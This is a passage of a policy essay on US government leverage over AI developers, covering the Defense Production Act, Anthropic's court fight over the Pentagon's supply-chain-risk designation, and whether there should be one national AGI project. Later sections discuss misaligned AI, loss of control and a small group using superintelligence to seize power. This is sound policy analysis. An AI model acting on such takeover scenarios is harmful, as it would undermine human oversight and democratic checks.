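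An order to retrain a model without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. Officials could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts are wary of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. In 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused the FBI's request to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the Act, however, so an AI developer might still lose. Forced retraining might also violate free speech if training choices count as expression, which courts have not settled.

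Demanding a model's weights raises another problem, because many developers sell access to their best models but not the weights themselves. The original Act had a separate title that let the government requisition property, but Congress let it lapse on 30 June 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mission Critical*. Officials would have to argue that the allocation clause grants the same power. Even if they succeeded, the Constitution would require the government to pay for the weights.

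### Seizing the steel mills and the railways

The Supreme Court ruled on the limits of government seizure in 1952. On 8 April, with American troops fighting in Korea and a steelworkers' strike hours away, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman informed Congress the next day, and it took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

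Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's seizure of the mills needed a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress, and had neither. Two laws at the time, including the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met them. The mills went back to their owners, and a 53-day strike followed.

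Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and his separate opinion became more influential than Black's. He placed presidential actions in three categories:

- When Congress has authorized an action, the president has his own powers plus all those Congress can give him, so courts will rarely stop him. A priority order for an existing AI service would probably belong here.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". The outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory. Much of AI policy is in this zone because Congress has passed so few rules.
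- When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure here, partly because Congress had laid down other procedures. It had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow seizures in labour disputes.

Seizing an AI developer without a new law might well fall into the last category, since Congress let the power to requisition lapse. But letting a power expire is weaker evidence of opposition than voting it down. The other seizure law from 1952, a section of the Selective Service Act, is still in force and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It is uncertain whether a data centre counts as a plant, or a model as something a plant produces.

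Even a clear victory in court might come too late for an AI developer. The steel case took 55 days from seizure to final ruling, and the owners got their mills back much as they had left them. Officials could copy a model's weights in far less time. A judge could order them to delete every copy, but the company would struggle to confirm that they had.

President Wilson's seizure of the railways in December 1917 had a firmer legal basis. A 1916 law allowed him to take over transport systems in wartime, and freight was piling up as the country mobilized for the First World War. In March 1918 Congress set the owners' compensation, based on their average income over the previous three years, and required federal control to end within 21 months of a peace treaty. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for Wilson, later asked for five more years, and the railway unions wanted permanent public ownership.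 Congress agreed to neither, and the owners took the railways back on 1 March 1920.

The railway takeover suggests that even full government control can end if Congress sets its terms early. But the 1920 law that returned the railways to private operation also gave federal regulators more power over rates and mergers, so the government kept some of its influence.

### The nationalization debate

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build superhuman AI. He argued that no start-up could protect such a technology from Chinese spies or be trusted to control it. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and work with the government as defence contractors do, and he did not expect it to simply confiscate them.

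By December 2026 there was no such project, and Trump had rejected nationalization. But it is too early to call the prediction wrong. Aschenbrenner allowed for a project built on contracts, so the project could also arrive gradually, without an announced takeover.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the government should take outright ownership of the companies. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says a few wealthy men should not control it. He notes that some AI researchers expect it to kill vast numbers of people, while outsiders cannot see into the companies well enough to judge their claims. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he says owners should receive nothing and calls the Defense Production Act a possible "lever of victory".

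The law offers Ackerman little support, because the Act no longer allows requisition and the Constitution requires compensation. He worries that AI is becoming embedded in what he calls the "Security State", but federal ownership could give even more control to the president, who commands that state. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies raises the same concern. Much would depend on who voted the public's shares. An independent board with fixed terms would leave the president less power than a cabinet secretary he could dismiss.

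Adam Thierer opposes government control in any form. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition among companies reveals which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He expects this to harm innovation and free speech, and prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. R Street generally favours free markets, but his warning about speech is relevant even to readers who don't, because officials who control a widely used model could influence what it tells people.

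Thierer's argument is less helpful on Ackerman's main worry, because competition can reveal which product customers prefer but may not stop a company from taking risks that fall on everyone else. Thierer also calls both equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization, although a passive stake like the one in Intel may leave a company more independent than a golden share does. Whether to merge the developers into one project is a separate question, since a government could own several competing companies.

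### Whether a lever works without being pulled

Baker argues that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", so the government can get what it wants without invoking the law. If he is right, counting only formal orders would underestimate the government's influence.

The clearest evidence comes from the law firms that Trump targeted in 2025. Nine firms promised a total of about $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported, and eight of them settled before any order named them. Four others went to court and won. Most of the nine therefore gave in to a threat that judges would probably have found unlawful.

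Anthropic, however, refused the Pentagon's terms despite Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, and within days the administration had apparently chosen a different punishment, as Lawfare reported. The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Presidents have some reason to use the Act carefully because they need Congress to renew it.

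Other developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. This is weak evidence of coercion, because they may have wanted the business. It is just as hard to tell whether the Accord's signatories were coerced. They accepted deadlines that no law required, but many developers already had internal safety teams, and some of their executives had been raising similar concerns for weeks.

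A threat may succeed without an order, lawsuit or vote. Researchers are therefore more likely to hear about companies that refused, which makes threats look less effective than they are. Critics of the government may make the opposite mistake and see coercion behind every agreement. There is stronger evidence of coercion when a company gives up something valuable soon after a threat and gets little in return. Intel partly fits this description because it gave up shares for money the government had already awarded it, but it was also freed from some of the conditions attached to that money.

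Threats probably work best when a developer loses little by giving in and going to court would be slow or uncertain. Officials could therefore benefit from the dispute over how far the Defense Production Act reaches, even if they would eventually lose in court. Congress could also weaken a threat by narrowing a power that no president has used. Under H.R. 7688, a defence secretary who threatened a developer with a compulsory order would need a public emergency declaration from the president to back it up.

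## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and two opposite court rulings

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, then sued over the punishment that followed. Within a month of each other, one federal court ruled that the government had retaliated illegally, and another upheld a very similar penalty under a different law. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a frontier AI developer can refuse the government and survive.

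### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the military policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

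In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI made possible, so a lawful programme could collect more about Americans than its users intended. On weapons, he said Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where mistakes could be so grave. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

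Then an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Amodei told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the officials began to question whether they could depend on Claude.

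Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

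President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth signed two designations, each under a different law. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the decision, sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close here".

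### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar wording in April. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run its own safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved.

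Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken over his company's business, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat. But Anthropic did want two limits that would hold even where the law permitted a use, while OpenAI relied mainly on existing law and its own technical controls. The executive branch interprets much of that law for itself, often in secret, so OpenAI's approach left more of the decision with the government.

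### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Hegseth's two designations relied on different laws with similar wording. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, as part of a defence act for 2011 because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" it.

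The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes its definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Most of the later argument was about whether "any person" and "manipulate" apply to a supplier that openly restricts its own product.

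To use either law, Hegseth had to find that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Neither law gave him a basis for ordering military suppliers to cut all ties with the company.

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. So the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing Lin's decision, and neither ruling overturned the other.

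### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Lin temporarily blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that officials punished it for protected speech and that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing.

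Lin's order relies heavily on the officials' statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". According to Lin, nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The government replied that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when Anthropic rejected their terms. This is a reasonable point about timing, but the Pentagon had tolerated the same restrictions for two years while granting the company security clearances. The Pentagon's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company.

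The memo also wrongly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. A deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The company can supply a new model, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before use. By the summer, the government had stopped defending the memo's claim. Lin ruled that officials had violated Anthropic's right to due process, partly because they didn't tell the company of their concerns before acting and so gave it no chance to correct them.

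Lin found that the designation also failed under § 3252, because the law is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its position openly. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that no statute supported his order to military suppliers. Before Lin blocked that order, it had already led law firms to begin advising military contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

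At one hearing, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

The D.C. Circuit had already been less sympathetic to Anthropic, refusing on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson,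 however, thought Hegseth had overreached spectacularly.

The court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

Anthropic argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should therefore mean something hostile too. Katsas disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were "noble", but in the majority's view the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply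 Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also had to decide whether the risk was serious, and it cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and did not find it persuasive. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

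The judges also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had been harmed, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm. In the majority's view, Hegseth acted because negotiations had failed. It also excused the lack of advance notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

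Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic's conduct met the definition. (The summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports the opposite, probably by mistake, since that was the majority's position.) President George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson, and Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, so the split did not follow party lines.

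The two rulings are compatible on the law, because a supplier can manipulate a product without being an adversary. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts, since Hegseth signed both designations on the same day over the same dispute. Lin has the better evidence on motive, because the officials wrote down their anger at Anthropic's publicity. But the officials might have excluded the company from military work even without the publicity, and refusing a contract term is hard to separate from publicly explaining the refusal.

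### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). It had described the dispute as a threat to national security, but a case can matter greatly to the military without raising a general point of law.

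Courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

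Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work. Civilian agencies can still buy it.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government has a serious argument. Unlike Amodei, the president is elected and answers for the conduct of a war. If each supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, military policy would depend partly on which company won the contract. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations.

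Commanders also need tools that will perform any lawful task, including tasks nobody foresaw when the contract was signed. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. That would be unworkable for an officer with minutes to respond to an attack.

Trust matters more with AI than with most equipment, because testing cannot reveal everything a model might do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on. That uncertainty could be dangerous even if the supplier never intends sabotage. If the Pentagon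 only cancelled its own contract, Claude could still reach it inside other contractors' products.

These arguments make a strong case for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for the designation. Anthropic had offered to leave, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to handle risky subcontractors. The restrictions were also purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on military systems. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond them.

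Anthropic's supporters worry more about what the government could do next. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. The firm advises contractors, so it has some reason to stress the dangers. The ruling does not go quite that far, because officials would still have to find a national-security risk and rule out milder measures. But the majority readily accepted Hegseth's findings on both points, which suggests these conditions may not protect a company from a determined secretary.

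AI developers are especially exposed, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, OpenAI manipulates its models just as Anthropic does. The Pentagon has no dispute with OpenAI now, but if the company refused a new demand, the government would already have the first part of a legal case against it.

### What it cost Anthropic to refuse

The contract itself was small. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so even the full $200 million would have been about 1.4 per cent of that. Spread over the agreement's two years, it would have been closer to 0.7 per cent. By the end of July the annualized figure had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters in August, which would bring the full contract down to about 0.3 per cent. (These figures project recent revenue over a whole year, so they exaggerate what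 a fast-growing company has actually earned.)

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of orders could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

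Hegseth's order to military suppliers could have done even more damage. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the order would have forced both companies to choose between Anthropic and the military. Turkish media outlets faced similar pressure through their owners' public contracts.

Anthropic's growth since February suggests that a large developer can survive the narrower § 4713 ban, which remained in force throughout. The growth does not prove that Anthropic could have survived all the government's measures against it. Lin gave the government's revenue figures little weight because they dated from after her injunction.

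In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities that the government wanted. The White House was soon discussing ways to work with the company. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around the same time.

Other institutions helped too. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) came from WilmerHale, one of the law firms that had fought Trump's executive orders instead of settling. If all those firms had settled, Anthropic might have found it harder to hire a leading firm to sue the same administration.

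A smaller developer would have fewer of these advantages and would probably accept the terms. Suppose it earned $300 million a year and the Pentagon provided $100 million of that, the same yearly amount as Anthropic's agreement at its maximum. Refusing would cost it a third of its income even before any designation. Its investors might not wait six months for a judgment, and officials would have little reason to keep negotiating if another company sold a similar model.

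## One national AI project or several companies

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and stay in business, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. Neither would have been possible if only one organization in the country could train the most advanced models. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has called for a "Manhattan Project 2" to keep America ahead in AI, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project 2 is launched*. The phrase may mean little more than public money and government laboratories. The United States has not so far tried a centralized project, in which the government would merge the leading developers or shut down all but one.

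### How one project would concentrate power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this choice in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or exceed people at all kinds of intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson identify three ways a single project would concentrate power.

A single project would have no domestic competitors. Today OpenAI's engineers can test a Google model and publicly describe its faults, and they have a commercial reason to do so. In a centralized project, most people with the skill to spot misconduct would work for the same employer. Competition also gives developers a reason to show that their systems serve society and are not biased towards the developer's interests.

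The public would probably have less access to advanced AI under a single national project. Companies that compete for customers have to sell better models sooner, to more people and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best model to itself, because nobody else would offer anything similar. Newspapers, courts and opposition parties might then have to scrutinize an executive that used much better AI than they did.

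A single national project would also work more closely with the government than several companies would. The president and senior officials have limited time, so they can work more closely with each project if there are fewer projects. The project would also gain access to other state resources, and both the project and the government would become less independent.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They call their analysis a rough research note and say that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. They could be wrong if, for example, the government can protect only one project from spies, or regulation fails to restrain several competing companies. They recommend work on good versions of both arrangements, because they think how well AI projects are run matters more than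 how many there are.

### Whether competition sustains itself

A single project could have built-in checks. It might only train the basic model and test its safety, then share the model with private companies that would adapt it and compete to sell it. Congress could also forbid the project to lobby or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these rules would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Officials can suspend a rule about sharing models and lose nothing, whereas a company has a reason to keep selling its best model even if no law requires it, because it would otherwise lose customers to a competitor.

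But competition may not last without help either, because training costs push the industry towards fewer companies. Hadshar and Davidson reason that a second developer has an incentive to enter if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training costs $100 billion, two companies that split a $250 billion market equally would each receive $125 billion and cover their training costs. In a $150 billion market, they would each receive $75 billion and lose money. The real threshold is probably higher, because two companies would undercut each other's prices.

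One developer could also pull far ahead once AI can do AI research. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight and requiring the leader to sell competitors access to its models. A later government could repeal these measures, so the difference between relying on rival companies and relying on a single project's internal rules is one of degree. Still, a government would need time to eliminate several rich companies and would probably face lawsuits, while it could quietly ignore the internal rules of a secret project.

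Several companies might also fail to check the government if they all depended on it for most of their income. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon benefited from competition because it quickly found another supplier in OpenAI. But Anthropic earned very little of its revenue from the military, so the dispute does not show what happens when the government is the dominant customer.

If the government were their dominant customer, AI companies would still have a reason to expose each other's technical failures, since this could win them the next contract. They would have much less reason to expose how the government used their products, and secrecy rules might forbid it. Competition would therefore do more to protect the government from bad models than to protect the public from government misuse of AI. The number of developers may matter less for pluralism than how many other customers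 each one has.

A sole supplier could in theory resist government demands more effectively than one of several companies, because the government could not replace it. But that would also give officials a strong reason to take control of it before it refused anything.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, and in the chapter *IV. The Project* he explains why he thinks the country needs one. One reason is the risk of Chinese espionage, since anyone who stole a model would have the system itself.

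*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation based largely on interviews, gives some support for this worry. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone access and copy some of the company's most valuable work. He said they went unfixed for months after staff reported them. The researcher is anonymous and does not know whether OpenAI has since fixed the flaws.

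A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also tempt spies more, and if it grew very large, it would give them more buildings and employees to target. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, though they say they are not security experts. Critics reply that spies would attack the weakest company.

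Slowing down might also be easier with a single project. Companies that fear one another may neglect safety, and Aschenbrenner points out that they would have to coordinate if the country wanted to use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems. The director of a single project could order a delay. But competition can also reward safety if customers can recognize it, and a national project might prompt China to speed up. Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but they cannot tell whether it would make the race with China more or less intense.

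Aschenbrenner's argument about who should be in command is harder to answer. He fears that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could overthrow the government. The American military could already seize power, he writes, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders hold it back. He adds that nobody tries to restrain the government by giving private companies nuclear weapons. He considers this constitutional chain of command much safer than trusting executives, and notes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

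Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how strong those public institutions are. He published it in June 2024, before the sharp fall in V-Dem's score for legislative checks on the president. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a government monopoly on the best AI could leave newspapers and courts without a technology they need for their work, while a monopoly on nuclear bombs takes no tools away from them. He expects private civilian uses to flourish once the danger has passed, but the government would presumably decide when that was.

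Some people who have planned for a national project share these worries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 report on a project under direct government control, proposes seven features to reduce its risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that American checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". It recommends requiring several leaders to approve each major decision, letting overseers speak directly to researchers, and protecting whistleblowers. These safeguards would matter most in a project created to win a race, but they would also be hardest to maintain there, because checks take time and the need for secrecy keeps the group in charge small.

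### The risk of losing control of AI

Hadshar and Davidson estimate a less than 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. They acknowledge that many people give higher figures and that they have not modelled how the risks compare. Commenters objected that the whole analysis depends on this low estimate. People can abuse an AI's power only if they control the AI, so if they are likely to lose control, concentrated power is a smaller part of the danger.

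Suppose that centralizing AI development would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a third. For someone who puts that risk at 9 per cent, it would fall by 3 percentage points, which they might reasonably think too little to justify a greater risk of dictatorship. For someone who puts it at 60 per cent, it would fall by 20 points, and they might accept the greater risk of dictatorship.

One commenter compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains some dangerous AIs. If each project independently had a 10 per cent chance of producing one, three projects would have about a 27 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9³). That chance would be lower if the projects used similar methods, because they would tend to succeed or fail together, and higher if competition made each of them careless.

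*America's Superintelligence Project* reports that researchers typically put the risk of losing control of superintelligence between 10 and 80 per cent. This range comes from conversations with only twelve current and former employees of leading developers, but it suggests that Hadshar and Davidson are unusually optimistic. But a high estimate favours centralizing only if a single project would be safer, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would be much safer, mainly because they expect China to race harder in response.

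### An advantage abroad is also an advantage at home

Many supporters of a national project want it because they think America must beat China. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticize this reasoning by accepting its assumptions and asking what else follows from them.

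They grant that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. In that case, rival states might attack to stop an American project before it succeeded. Sudden progress would also leave little time to learn how to control the AI. If superintelligence could defeat China's armed forces, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the United States. Those people might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services. A race would add to the danger because they would work quickly, in secret and without public input.

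This conclusion about domestic power needs several assumptions:

- The leap in capability must be sudden enough that nobody else has time to catch up, and large enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence.
- A few people must be able to use the system without much help. The armed forces already have overwhelming superiority over civilians, but a small group cannot easily use it against them because too many soldiers would have to cooperate.
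- The system must obey these people even when their orders are illegal. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions.

If AI improves gradually, the argument for racing is much weaker. Katzke and Futerman expect that other countries would then keep up, and that a state might gain more from using AI throughout its economy than from inventing it first. No state would be likely to gain a decisive advantage, so the danger of sudden domination at home would also shrink.

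But gradual progress would not necessarily prevent power from concentrating at home. China can build its own advanced AI, while Congress, a newspaper or a state government cannot, and under a centralized project no other American company could build it for them. A six-month lead might barely affect the balance between two great powers, but it could matter a great deal at home if only the executive branch had the best model. Gradual progress would therefore help pluralism most if several developers sold what they built.

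Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence at all. They do not argue for leaving it to private companies, because if progress were sudden, the winning company could dominate the country just as a government project could.

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

The secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs is the closest American precedent for a centralized AI project. Aschenbrenner writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about it, and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials of an AI project. He is only partly right about the history, because according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed Vice President Henry Wallace in October 1941. Harry Truman, vice president when Franklin Roosevelt died in 1945, received a proper explanation only after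 becoming president.

In 1944, congressional leaders put $800 million for the Manhattan Project into a bill under an innocuous description, and only seven or eight lawmakers knew about the project, as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

This arrangement was under strain by February 1945, when Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. The project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress had heard rumours of waste. In a closed session, officials told a House subcommittee that they had spent $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several other questions. The War Department had also refused to let then-Senator Truman's committee visit a site in Washington state. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's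 *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

Congressman Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that funded the army, was more persistent and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was. He then recommended showing Engel a rough account of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him for a while. Congress had some leverage through its control of the budget, but most members could use it only to ask about waste. They could not debate whether to build the weapon because they did not know what it was.

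The secrecy was less effective against foreign spies. According to an internal history written in 1944, officials had stopped any substantial leak, but Aftergood (2014) notes in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong, because key information reached the Soviet Union. A single secret project can evidently hide its purpose from most of Congress and still fail to keep its secrets from a foreign government.

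### Civilian control with the secrecy left in place

After the war, Congress debated who should control atomic energy. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a civilian commission. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, objected that the bill had weak security provisions and gave the military too small a role, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Congress passed a version of it anyway, and the Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946. The act established a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

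McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. Quist explains that legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet espionage in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final law restricted nearly all information about atomic energy. Such information was "born classified", meaning the restrictions applied from the moment anyone produced it, even someone outside the government. Late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

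Congress secured much better information for some of its members. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* was meant to keep Congress "currently informed", and a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive authority over nuclear legislation until 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that some have called it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. But the committee deliberated in great secrecy and did not share its access to information, so other members, like the public, had to trust it.

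The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a fairly encouraging precedent for whether civilians could take over a national AI project, but a less encouraging one for how much they would tell the public. Congress passed it a year after the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the Manhattan Project's purpose. An AI project might become just as powerful without any comparable event to prompt Congress to act.

Unlike a centralized AI project, the Manhattan Project did not require the government to take over or close existing competitors, because no American company had been trying to build an atomic bomb. If the government centralized AI development, the country would lose companies that can now refuse a contract or take the government to court.

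## How technology companies joined government surveillance after 11 September 2001

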